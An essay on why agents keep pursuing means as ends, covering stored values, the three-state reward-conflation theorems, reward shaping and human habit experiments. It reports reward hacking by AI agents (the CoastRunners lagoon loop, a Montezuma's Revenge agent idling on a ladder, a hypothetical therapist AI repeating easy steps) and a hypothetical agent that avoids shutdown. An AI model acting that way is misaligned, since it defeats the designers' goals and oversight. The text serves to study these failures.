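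How well a stored value serves an agent depends on how often circumstances change and whether the agent notices. Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, give the example of a tourist who studies the bus and metro routes on her first visit to a city and reuses her plan on later visits. As long as the network and her preferences stay the same, replanning would give the same result, so she loses nothing by skipping it. If a station closes, she has to replan. In their simulations, an agent that misses such a change keeps acting as it did before.

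Under the rule proposed by Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, an agent estimates the benefit of planning only from the spread of its stored values, without consulting its model of the world. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that spoken instructions would be a problem for this rule, because they change the agent's model but not its stored values. An agent that has just heard that the chest is missing might still judge that the key isn't worth thinking about.

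These accounts treat the two strategies as serving the same ends. Daw and colleagues contrast this view with one from economics, in which impulsive or emotional influences interfere with a more rational planner. On their account, the agent walks to the key because one of its two ways of estimating what serves its ends is out of date, not because it wants keys for their own sake.

(Some researchers doubt that habits involve stored values at all. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, recall the older view that a stimulus can trigger a habit directly. A habit of that kind would contain no estimate for a wasted trip to lower, so it would have to fade in some other way.)

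### Plans that end in a stored value

An agent doesn't have to choose between planning everything and planning nothing. It can plan a few steps ahead and then use a stored value for whatever lies beyond. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit". An agent that looks three steps ahead, for example, values a course of action at

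r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q

where the three rewards come from its model and Q is the stored value of the best action in the last situation it considers. Looking no steps ahead gives a pure habit, and looking far enough ahead gives pure planning. When Keramati and colleagues gave volunteers 0.7 seconds for each choice instead of 2, they planned fewer steps ahead and relied more on stored values.

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, also combine search with learned estimates. AlphaZero looks some moves ahead, but the search seldom reaches the end of the game, so it must estimate how good the position is where the search stops.

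The agent's model of the world is now completely accurate and includes the fact that the chest is gone. If the agent plans one step ahead, it subtracts 1 for fetching the key from the stored value of 9 for having it, and gets 8. If it plans two steps ahead, it gets to the place where the chest used to be, which is worth 0, so the total is 0 − 1 = −1. The agent that plans only one step ahead will therefore fetch the key, even though its model contains enough information to show that this is a mistake.

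The agent will also pursue the key intelligently. If someone locks the gate on the usual path, the agent can find another path, and if a neighbour has taken the key, the agent can offer to buy it. A simple habit of walking down the path would fail at the locked gate. Within each plan, the agent treats the key as an end, because it ranks its options by how easily they lead to the key and doesn't consider what happens after that. Flexible, resourceful pursuit of a means is therefore poor evidence that the agent wants it for its own sake.

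Plans involving money and power are especially likely to stop short in this way. Someone comparing two job offers judges the higher salary by a stored sense of what money is worth, without tracing it through to every meal and holiday it might pay for. That may be the only practical way to compare the offers, since a resource with thousands of possible uses creates thousands of branches to evaluate.

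Stored values can also narrow the options before planning begins. Morris et al. propose that people use stored values to generate a short list of actions that are usually good, then use planning to choose among them. If spending her savings has seldom seemed like a good idea, a retiree may not think of it when it would be, however carefully she weighs the options she does think of.

### An old estimate and a new end

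An agent that plans as far as the key looks very like an agent for which the key is an end. The difference appears over time. Take the agent that gives holding a key a utility of 2 in itself, on top of what the chest brings. Let it learn by the same rule, at the same rate, from the same trips. Before the chest disappeared, its stored value for the errand was 11. Afterwards each trip still brings it 2, so after n trips its estimate is

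2 + 9 × 0.9ⁿ

This falls towards 2 and never drops below the trip's cost of 1. Both agents set out every time for the first 21 trips, so an observer watching the path could not tell them apart. After that, only one agent keeps setting out, and it does so indefinitely.

Deeper planning also distinguishes the two agents. If the first agent looks one step past the key, it finds that the trip is worth −1, whereas the second still finds the 2 however far ahead it looks. An agent can also correct a stored value without making a trip. Dolan and Dayan describe a technique called DYNA, in which an agent uses its model to simulate experience and trains its stored values on the results. If the model includes the missing chest, 21 simulated trips would spare the agent any real ones. Replaying memories of old trips would instead reinforce the stored value, since the chest in them is usually full. No amount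 of accurate simulation would remove the second agent's reason for going, because it likes the keys themselves.

Storing values therefore explains why an agent keeps pursuing a means after it has stopped serving its purpose, but storage alone does not turn the means into an end. The first agent has only an outdated estimate of the key's usefulness, which experience corrects. The pursuit becomes permanent only if something prevents the correction or makes the means itself count as reward.

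The agent may lose track of where a value came from. Daw and colleagues describe stored values as divorced from the outcomes that produced them. If the agent has stored a value of 9 for the key, it can't tell from that number whether it wants the key for the contents of a chest or because it enjoyed the key itself.

Forgetting why a stored value is high is not enough to turn a means into an end, because the learning rule will still lower the value after the next wasted trip. But forgetting makes another mistake easy. Suppose the agent has to tell a helper what it wants and reads the answer off its stored values, so that the helper's list of ends includes "key: 9". The helper gets a reward of 9 for each key and loses 1 fetching it, so it will keep fetching keys forever. Finding the chest gone cannot lower the 9, because the helper treats it as a reward, and the learning rule takes rewards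 as given. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an estimate of someone's goals that makes this mistake as conflating reward and value. An agent might also make the mistake about itself, by inferring what it cares about from what it feels drawn to.

The agent may also never have occasion to test the estimate. The key-fetcher stopped because each trip ended at the place where the chest had been. An agent that keeps its key in a drawer has no such experience. Each day it predicts 9, receives nothing, and is again in a situation with a stored value of 9. With a discount factor of 1, the prediction error is 0 + 9 − 9 = 0, and the estimate never changes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would shrink by 0.1% a day and take about six years to fall below 1.

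A saver can overestimate what her money is worth to her for decades without finding out. If her balance grows as expected, nothing disappoints her, and only spending would show her what the money can still do for her. Agents normally correct overestimates faster than underestimates, because they act on an overestimate and discover the error. Accumulation is an exception because the agent can act on the overestimate by acquiring more of the thing, which doesn't test its value.

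An agent may even avoid the test. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) considers agents that seek outcomes better than they predicted. Such an agent is drawn to a goal according to the goal's true value minus the agent's estimate of it. When the estimate is too high, the difference is negative, so the agent tends to avoid information that would lower the estimate. Gershman links this to people at risk of Huntington's disease who underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. A saver who would rather not know what her money could buy at her age might be a milder case. Her estimate of the money's value may last as long as an end would, but it is still an estimate and should give way if something forces her to find out.

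People may also store goals, not just actions. According to *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), people can select a goal by habit and plan how to reach it. *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone with a habit of exercising, who may pursue the same goal by going to the gym one day and looking up information about training the next. In the paper's experiment, people performed better at a task rule that had earned them more rewards, and this advantage lasted after the rewards stopped, although they were no worse at switching to other rules.

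While an agent pursues a stored goal, the goal can count as a reward in the strict sense. Gershman describes agents that alternate between choosing a goal and pursuing it. During pursuit, they receive a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. This saves computation because they don't have to reconsider all their other aims at every step. He acknowledges that these agents may persist with a bad goal, but suggests that persistence can be useful when many goals compete for attention or rewards are rare.

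Such an agent treats the key as an end for an afternoon. What it does the next morning depends on how it chooses goals. If it judges goals by the reward they eventually lead to, the stored value of choosing the key falls with each wasted trip, as the stored value of the errand did. In Gershman's own proposal, agents choose goals that are likely to bring a pleasant surprise, so they soon stop choosing a key they can reliably fetch. But if an agent counts reaching the key as a reward when it decides whether to choose the key again, each success gives it a reason to do so. If that reward outweighs the effort of the trip, the agent will keep fetching the key, like the agent that wanted keys for their own sake from the start.

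Stored ways of framing a decision may also outlive the values behind them. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) imagines Masha, an atheist who grew up observing Jewish religious law. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, which can lead to a different meal than asking whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz argues that Masha therefore still values aspects of her former life, even though she has sincerely rejected its rules. She says that the argument depends on limits to computation and does not apply to ideal agents. It is less clear that Masha's habit of asking this question amounts to having an end. If she would happily eat a cheeseburger once somebody suggested it, the old division affects what she considers without giving her any reason to keep meat and dairy apart. A retiree who still begins every decision by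 asking whether it will add to her savings could be in the same position, and asking her a different question might be enough to change what she chooses.

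## What an ideal optimizer does when its objective already pays for means

The helper with "key: 9" on its list of ends reasons perfectly well. The mistake happened before it started, when someone copied a stored value into a list of rewards. People who build learning systems can make the same mistake. An optimizer that never confuses its own means with its own ends may then spend all its time on something its designers wanted only as a means. (Trained agents sometimes also form the wrong goal when the reward is right, which is a separate problem.)

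Designers often reward means on purpose. An agent rewarded only for finishing a long task may take a very long time to finish it once, and until then it has no reward to learn from. Reward shaping adds rewards for steps along the way. A bounded learner may badly need these extra rewards, though an ideal maximizer wouldn't. But they remain in the objective after the agent has learned the task, and a better optimizer will exploit them more thoroughly.

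### Three states and a small mistake

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives an exact definition of conflation. Let r be the true reward, which expresses what people want for its own sake, and let r̂ be the proxy reward, which the agent actually maximizes. V is the value of a state if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. The proxy conflates reward and value if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V

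for some positive number c, some constant k, and some β that is above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c and k only change the scale and the zero point, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and they don't affect which behaviour is best. The degree of conflation is β. When it is close to 0, the proxy is almost the true reward, and when it is 1, the proxy pays for value alone.

The paper applies this definition to an environment with three states: a common state, a means and an end. In each state the agent can move or stay. If it tries to move from the common state, it reaches the means with a small probability ε and otherwise remains there. From the means, moving always takes it to the end, and from the end it always returns to the common state. The reward per step is 0 in the common state, −1 at the means and a large value M at the end.

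Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that goes to the means and stays there averages −1, which is the worst possible.

Suppose the designer gets every reward right except the one for the means, which she sets at 1 instead of −1. Staying at the means earns a proxy reward of 1 on every step. Completing the cycle earns 101 in 102 steps, or about 0.99 per step. A perfect optimizer therefore stays at the means forever. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 for the means has this effect, even though the end still has a reward of 100.

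The end's large reward adds little to the agent's total reward because the agent can be at the end less than 1% of the time. It can be at the means all the time, so even a small error in the reward for the means recurs on every step.

Conflation easily produces an error of this size. Because the run never ends, the paper measures value relative to the average reward. Starting from the means, the agent earns 99 over two steps before returning to the common state. Two average steps would have earned 1.94, so the means is worth 97.06 more than the common state. The table gives the proxy rewards for a conflation degree of 0.03.

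| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward at β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| End | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

The proxy rewards for the common state and the end are almost exactly right, but the proxy reward for the means is well above 0.99, so the optimizer stays at the means. With these values of M and ε, this happens whenever β is above about 0.02. Below that, the optimizer still completes the cycle and the conflation does no harm. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so it falls as the end becomes rarer and more rewarding.

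Theorem 1 generalizes this for the three-state environment. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy (a rule for what to do in each state) that maximizes the average proxy reward earns an average true reward of −1. The proof shows that M above 9/β² and ε below β/3 are sufficient. These bounds are stricter than necessary. When β is 0.03, they require M above 10,000, although 100 is enough if ε is 0.01.

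### When conflation does harm

The paper attributes the result to two features of the environment. The agent can rarely revisit high-reward states, and it can often revisit some state that has high value but a reward well below average.

Both features of the example matter. If ε were 1, the agent would return to the means at once and could reach the end every third step, so even complete conflation would not make it stay at the means. If the agent could not stay at the means, it could collect the reward for the means only by going on to the end, so rewarding the means too much would be harmless. And if the means had a true reward of 2 per step, staying there would be the best policy.

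How well an agent optimizes the proxy also affects how much true reward it earns. Under the proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the means, an agent could toss a coin at each step there to decide whether to move on. This agent spends two steps at the means on average and earns a true reward of about 0.95 per step, almost as much as the intended policy. Its proxy reward is only 1% below the maximum, which the perfect optimizer reaches by giving up the end entirely.

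Patience also affects whether the optimizer moves on from the means. Suppose the proxy for the means is 5 per step. An optimizer that discounts later rewards by 10% per step moves on, because 100 on the next step is worth 90 now, while 5 per step from now on is worth only 50. If it discounts them by only 1% per step, it stays. The theorem concerns long-run averages, which weight distant and near rewards equally, so it describes the most patient optimizer possible.

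*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves all this for one toy environment and leaves a more general theorem to future work. It also acknowledges that its definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of true reward and value. In the example, "severe" misalignment means earning −1 per step instead of 0.97, so the term does not necessarily imply a catastrophe.

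### Rewards learned from people's choices

Many designers show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which clip is better, and fit a reward to the answers instead of writing one by hand. The usual method assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with more reward.

But people also look ahead when they compare clips of behavior. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and incurs a small penalty for each step. In one clip it takes one step away from the treasure, and in another, two steps towards it. The first clip has the smaller penalty, yet most people would prefer the second because it leaves the robot closer to the treasure. Someone who cares only about winning at chess may likewise prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen.

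Marklund and Van Roy therefore suggest that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends. Theorem 2 of the later paper shows that the usual method, when it learns from such people, produces complete conflation (β = 1). The theorem assumes unlimited answers to questions that link all the states, each comparing two single steps from the same state. The reward for the starting state is the same in both clips and cancels out, so the answers depend only on the values of the two states reached. The method treats the answers as depending only on rewards, so it gives each state a reward equal to its value, apart from a constant.

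In the three-state example, the person's answers would seem sensible. Asked whether the agent should stay at the means or go on to the end, she compares a value of 97.06 with one of 99.03, and the model predicts that she chooses the end about 88% of the time. The learned reward is also higher for the end than for the means. But the optimizer stays at the means, despite most of her answers, because it can collect 97.06 on every step there, whereas completing the cycle averages only about 1.9.

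According to Theorem 3, this happens for any ε below 1 if M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). If ε is 0.01, M only has to exceed about 1.01, so the reward at the end no longer has to be huge. The theorem assumes that the person knows the true values and answers only one-step questions. With longer clips, the usual method learns a blend of reward and value, and the amount of harm depends on the blend.

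Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting a reward and a value together to a person's choices between clips. In their model, each state the agent passes through in a clip contributes only its reward, and the last state contributes its value. Comparing clips that end with a queen's capture to clips that continue past it can therefore help show whether the person wants the capture for itself. They prove that, under two assumptions about her preferences, this method recovers a reward that matches her ends even if her beliefs are wrong. For example, if she wrongly thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, her mistake changes the learned values but not the reward. They also recovered the reward in computational tests with mistaken beliefs.

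This method depends on people choosing roughly as the model assumes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* adds that perfectly separating means from ends may be too difficult, and in its example, conflating them even slightly is enough to cause misalignment.

### Bicycles, boats and ladders

Designers met the problem long before anyone proved these theorems. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. (Some later accounts put the circles around the goal.)

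Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle problem to a row of positions. The agent gets a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If it doesn't discount later rewards, it can collect more than 100 this way and has no reason to finish.

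OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case, in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game to be finishing a boat race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. The case is cruder than the three-state example because the game did not directly reward progress around the course.

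The closest match to the three-state example comes from Atari agents trained on learned rewards. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) fitted rewards to comparisons between clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. They then froze some of the learned rewards that had worked well and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of the nine games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward had kept changing during training. The new agents' learned reward went up while their game score collapsed.

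*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, where it has to cross a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The agent stopped at the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level ended the game, so the agent could collect that reward only once, but it could keep collecting the learned reward for the top rung by staying there.

It is less clear that the learned reward was wrong because people had looked ahead. In most of these experiments, the comparisons came from a program that picked the clip with the higher true game reward, without looking ahead. If those comparisons produced the reward for the top rung, the error must have had another cause. Perhaps clips in which the agent earned points also showed it on the ladder, and training assigned reward to both. The behaviour fits the theory, but Theorem 2 may not explain its cause.

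The experiments with human judges are better evidence that foresight affects a learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This produced what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. The agent did clearly worse with human judgments than with the program's in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, although labelling errors and a dislike of seeing the character die also contributed in Montezuma's Revenge. It did better with human judgments in Beamrider, probably because the judges' hints helped.

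Exploitation persisted only when the researchers froze the reward. When they kept collecting comparisons during training, judges could mark down the new behaviour as soon as it became common. This solution works only if someone notices the behaviour and can correct the reward.

### Two hypothetical cases

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then builds up to longer periods. A reward function learned from therapists' choices might include a bonus for each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so an AI that maximized this function could get more reward by repeating the first exercise than by completing the treatment. A provider would probably notice and patch this, but the AI might then find another step to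 repeat.

In the paper's other hypothetical case, people want the agent to shut down. The usual worry is that an agent will resist being switched off because staying on is a convergent means. Here, closing files and handing over work have a high value because they are steps towards shutdown, and a conflated reward directly rewards the agent for taking them. The agent can shut down only once, and it receives no more reward afterwards. It may therefore stay on and keep taking steps towards shutdown without ever shutting down.

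The reward makes taking steps towards shutdown an end for such an agent. Staying on is still a means of taking more of those steps, although the paper describes the agent as treating self-preservation as an end. If the steps were no longer rewarded, the agent would lose this reason for staying on. The case is a thought experiment, and in practice an agent might not be able to repeat the steps indefinitely. But it shows that an agent could avoid shutdown because its designers rewarded it for preparing to shut down.

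### A bonus the agent has to pay back

Designers can reward progress without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, showed how. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential. Whenever the agent goes from a state s to a state s′, she adds to its true reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

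where γ is the discount factor. If there is no discounting, the agent receives a state's potential on entering it and pays it back on leaving.

In the three-state example, let the potentials be 0 for the common state, 97 for the means and 99 for the end. The agent gets a bonus of 97 when it reaches the means and 2 more when it goes on to the end, then loses 99 when it returns to the common state, so the bonuses for the whole cycle add up to 0. Each step it stays at the means gives a bonus of 97 − 97 = 0. The cycle therefore still averages 0.97 and staying still averages −1.

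The same cancellation works with discounting. For an agent that passes through states with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on, the total discounted bonus is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. The total depends only on where the agent started, which its choices cannot change. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal as well. (If the task ends and there is no discounting, the final state must have a potential of 0, so that the agent pays back everything it has received.)

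On Klassen's row of positions, this means subtracting 3 for each step back as well as adding 3 for each step forward. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can make the best policy worse in some environments, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment to be sure it is safe.

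Such bonuses can still make learning much faster. Ng and colleagues tested them on grids where an agent had to reach the opposite corner, sometimes after collecting numbered flags in order. They set the potentials using rough estimates of the remaining distance, and the agents learned substantially faster. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, because the agent would then need to look only one step ahead. Rewarding changes in these values would therefore give the three-state agent the best possible guidance, even though adding the values themselves to its reward on every step ruins its behavior.

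Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why this kind of bonus is harmless. It proves that an agent with these bonuses learns exactly like one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its stored values. The designer is in effect giving the agent an initial estimate of how useful each state is. If the estimate is wrong, experience corrects it, just as wasted trips corrected the key-fetcher's estimate. Experience can't correct an ordinary bonus, because the learning rule takes rewards as given.

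A learned reward can sometimes provide the same protection. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers people who judge each action by its advantage, which measures how much worse it is than the best action available. The best action has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. In the three-state example, moving on from the means has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of −1.97, so an agent that treats advantages as rewards moves on. Using exact advantages as rewards preserves the best policy, but agents did poorly in tests where the learned reward only approximated them. Marklund and Van Roy add that inferring a person's ends from advantages requires the person's beliefs about the world to be correct.

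The method of Ng and colleagues also requires the designer to know the true reward, so that she can add the bonus to it. If she has only a learned number for each state, she can't tell how much of it is reward and how much is value. Rewarding the agent only for changes in that number would not solve the problem, because the changes would add up to 0 whether the agent completed a cycle or stayed at the means. The optimizer would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

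## Experiments on animals and people

An agent that relies on an outdated stored value will pursue a useless means for a while, and one that mistakes the stored value for a reward will pursue the means indefinitely. To learn whether people who cling to money or power do either, we need experiments that make a means useless and check whether the subject still pursues it. Psychologists have run such experiments on rats since the early 1980s. Later experiments on people have given much less consistent results.

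### Rats that press for food they no longer want

In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Christopher Adams trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500. He then taught some of the rats in each group to dislike the pellets by pairing the pellets with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When he gave all the rats access to the lever again, it no longer delivered pellets, and he counted their presses. Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others if they had made 100 rewarded presses in training, but about as much as the others if they had made 500.

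*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that an animal will press less in this test only if it knows that pressing produces the pellets and takes account of what the pellets are now worth to it. Moderately trained rats evidently do both. Researchers get the same pattern when they let rats eat their fill instead of making them sick. Studies of rats with brain damage suggest that separate circuits support habits and goal-directed actions.

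This result is good evidence that repetition alone can make an animal slow to drop a means. The two groups of rats had the same food, the same nausea and the same lever, and differed only in how often they had pressed it. An ideal maximizer would drop a means that no longer served its ends, however often it had used it before. But the result gives no reason to think the overtrained rats had come to want lever-pressing for its own sake. They were in the box where they had always pressed, and an old stored value for pressing or a direct link between the box and the movement would produce the same behaviour.

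### Attempts to train habits into people

If the same process explains why people cling to money, then people too should keep working for a reward they no longer want after enough practice. For years the only experiment to find this was by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009). They taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, over one day or three, and then had them eat one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing.

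De Wit and colleagues tried to produce a similar effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016 and failed every time. In the first, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to the left or right wrist. One group practised each response twice, and the other group practised each response 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. Both groups mostly stopped using the pedal they no longer needed. Responses on that side fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% on the side where students still expected shocks.

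The second experiment replaced the shocks with a loud noise in one ear and gave people 4, 48 or 96 practice trials with each signal. The group with the most practice was, if anything, more flexible than the middle group. In the third, 43 people won fictitious coins by pressing the right key for each picture, practising some responses 160 times and others 32 times. After a "stock market crash", some coins cost points instead of earning them, and players had about a second to decide whether to press. The last two experiments used Tricomi's snack task. More practice did not make people less flexible in any of them. Small samples don't easily explain this, because de Wit and colleagues chose group sizes with about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as Tricomi's. (They acknowledge that three of their tasks differed so much from hers that her result was a poor guide to the sample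 they needed.)

Molinero and colleagues instead reversed the link between action and reward. In their first experiment, 50 students saw a shape on a screen and could press a key once a second. During training, a press brought coins 60% of the time and waiting brought nothing. In the test, a press still brought coins 60% of the time, but waiting brought them 90% of the time. The students had trained with one shape for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for only 6. Their pressing fell from 90% of the available seconds to 38% with the shape they had trained on more, and from 88% to 36% with the other. Two more experiments also found no effect of extra training.

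The students still pressed more than a third of the time when waiting would have earned them more. This may not have been habit, because they pressed just as often with the shape they had practised less. They also differed widely in whether they thought pressing now helped or hurt, so some of them may not have noticed the change.

Researchers disagree about what these failures mean. Pool and colleagues and, separately, Gera and colleagues repeated the snack experiment and again found no effect of extra training. But most people, whether they had trained for one day or three, had hardly cut back on the snack they were tired of. Both teams concluded that one day is enough to form a habit, so two more days had no further effect.

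Vázquez-Millán and colleagues doubt that strong habits form so quickly, and suspect that most of these people still wanted the snack. They argue that an animal whose habits reached full strength within a day would get stuck in routines suited to conditions that were about to change. They also point out that a snack's average rating can fall even when many individuals still like it. When they reanalysed the data from both studies, they found that the people for whom the devaluation had worked least well were more likely to keep pressing. Others may have kept pressing out of boredom or to do well in the experiment.

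Their own experiment, in which the devalued outcome cost students money, supports this reading. The 52 students with three days of training were no more habitual than the 55 with one day, and most students in both groups stopped pressing. If one day of training were enough to create strong habits, a more thorough devaluation should not have removed most of them.

People do show habits when they have to respond quickly. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) had people collect ice creams from passing vans and scooters. Some ice creams earned points and others lost them, and players had 600 milliseconds to press a key or hold back. When an ice cream that had earned points began to lose them, people pressed for it by mistake more often than for one that had always lost points. Extra practice made their responses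 feel more automatic but did not make them less flexible. After longer training, however, people whose responses felt more automatic made more of these mistakes. *A Novel Free-Operant Framework Enables Experimental Habit Induction in Humans* describes another task meant to produce habits, so earlier failures to produce them in people may partly reflect the choice of task.

A retiree has months, rather than 600 milliseconds, to decide whether to spend her savings. People in these experiments were good at abandoning practised actions when they had time to think and knew that the actions had become pointless. These results therefore give little support to the idea that people hoard money the way an overtrained rat presses a lever. But the training lasted three days at most, so the experiments can't rule out habits that take decades to form.

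### Choosing goals by habit

Another kind of experiment shows more clearly that people use stored values. In the usual version, called the two-step task, a player first chooses left or right. Left leads to a green screen 80% of the time and to a yellow one otherwise, and right does the reverse. On either screen, the player then makes a second choice, which may bring a reward.

Suppose a participant chooses left, lands on yellow by chance, and wins. If she is planning, she will conclude that yellow is good and choose right next time, because right usually leads there. If she is relying on stored values, she will choose left again, because she won after choosing it. People's choices show a mixture of the two.

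Some researchers argued that stored values were unnecessary to explain this. People might instead bundle two choices into a routine, as they do when tying a shoelace, and repeat the whole routine after a win. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) replaced the win or loss with rewards ranging from −5 to 5, so that the two explanations predicted different choices. They found evidence of both stored values and bundled routines.

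Stored values also seem to be related to persistence. In two experiments in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, people who planned more in a task of this kind changed their behavior more when the researchers later devalued one of the rewards. We would expect this if people persist because they have not recalculated the stored values. However, the finding is a correlation, and people who plan more may differ in other ways, such as how closely they follow instructions.

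In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris then asked whether people also store values for goals. Kool (2018) describes the design in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Players chose between two actions drawn from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue screen and actions 2 and 4 to a red one, so a player who chose action 1 was presumably aiming for blue. But any action occasionally led to a green screen instead.

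Suppose this player landed on green by accident and received a reward there. She would have learned nothing about blue from the reward, so a planner in her position would not have become more inclined to aim for blue. A habit of repeating rewarded actions would have made her more likely to choose action 1 again, but not action 3. Yet such rewards also affected how likely players were to choose action 3, which was like action 1 only in that it usually led to blue. Players had apparently attached the reward to the goal of reaching blue.

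This is the closest laboratory research has come to showing a means turning into an end. It could explain why people who keep accumulating money are often inventive about it, which simple habits cannot explain. A saver may move her money to a better account, look for a new tax allowance and cancel a subscription, all for the first time, because she has selected the goal "save more" by habit and is planning intelligently how to reach it.

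But blue was still only a means. Players wanted to reach it for the rewards that might follow, and a series of bad results should have put them off. To test whether blue had become an end, the researchers would have had to make it worthless, tell the players so, and see whether they still tried to reach it.

Ballard and colleagues came closer to running that test. Their 86 participants judged a field of moving shapes by colour, shape or direction, depending on a cue. Correct answers earned a reward 85% of the time under one rule and 15% of the time under the other two. After a six-minute break, participants repeated the task without rewards, which the researchers had told them to expect at the start of the session. They were still slightly more accurate and about 1.7% faster under the rule that had been rewarded more often. But the cue told them which rule to use on every trial, so the experiment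 shows that past rewards made people better at pursuing a goal, not that they would have chosen it once the rewards stopped.

### Points that buy ice cream

Unlike a blue screen, money can be counted, and counting may itself distort people's choices. In *Medium maximization* (2004), Hsee, Yu and colleagues offered one group of students a choice between a six-minute task that earned a gallon of vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task and vanilla.

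A second group could earn 60 points for six minutes of work or 100 points for seven. They knew that 50 to 99 points would buy the vanilla and 100 points the pistachio. The points had no other use, so the real choice was the same as before. Yet more than half of this group worked the extra minute and exchanged their points for pistachio.

Hsee and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of advantage. A hundred points look better than 60, even if they buy something that most people like less. According to the abstract of *Medium maximization*, points can also make an uncertain reward seem certain, or hide that extra effort brings smaller and smaller benefits. For example, if every hour of work earns 100 points, and 100 points buy a gallon of ice cream, the tenth hour looks as productive as the first, although most people would value the tenth gallon much less than the first.

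The students therefore probably misjudged how useful the points were, and did not want them for their own sake. Caution cannot explain the choice, because extra points did not protect against anything. It is harder to rule out that some students simply enjoyed getting the higher score. To check, we could let 60 points and 100 points earn the same tub and see who would still work an extra minute for 100.

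In two experiments with 2,205 participants, Spiller and Ariely (2020) found that people valued a gift card less if it could also buy things they liked less, even though they didn't have to buy those things. Someone with a $10 use and a $6 use for a card might average them and value the card at $8. This error disappeared when people first worked out which use they preferred. If people generally valued a currency for itself, they should instead tend to value it at more than the best thing it can buy. Gift cards differ from life savings, but here too people judged a means by its uses, and judged it badly until they thought about what they wanted.

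### Working until tired

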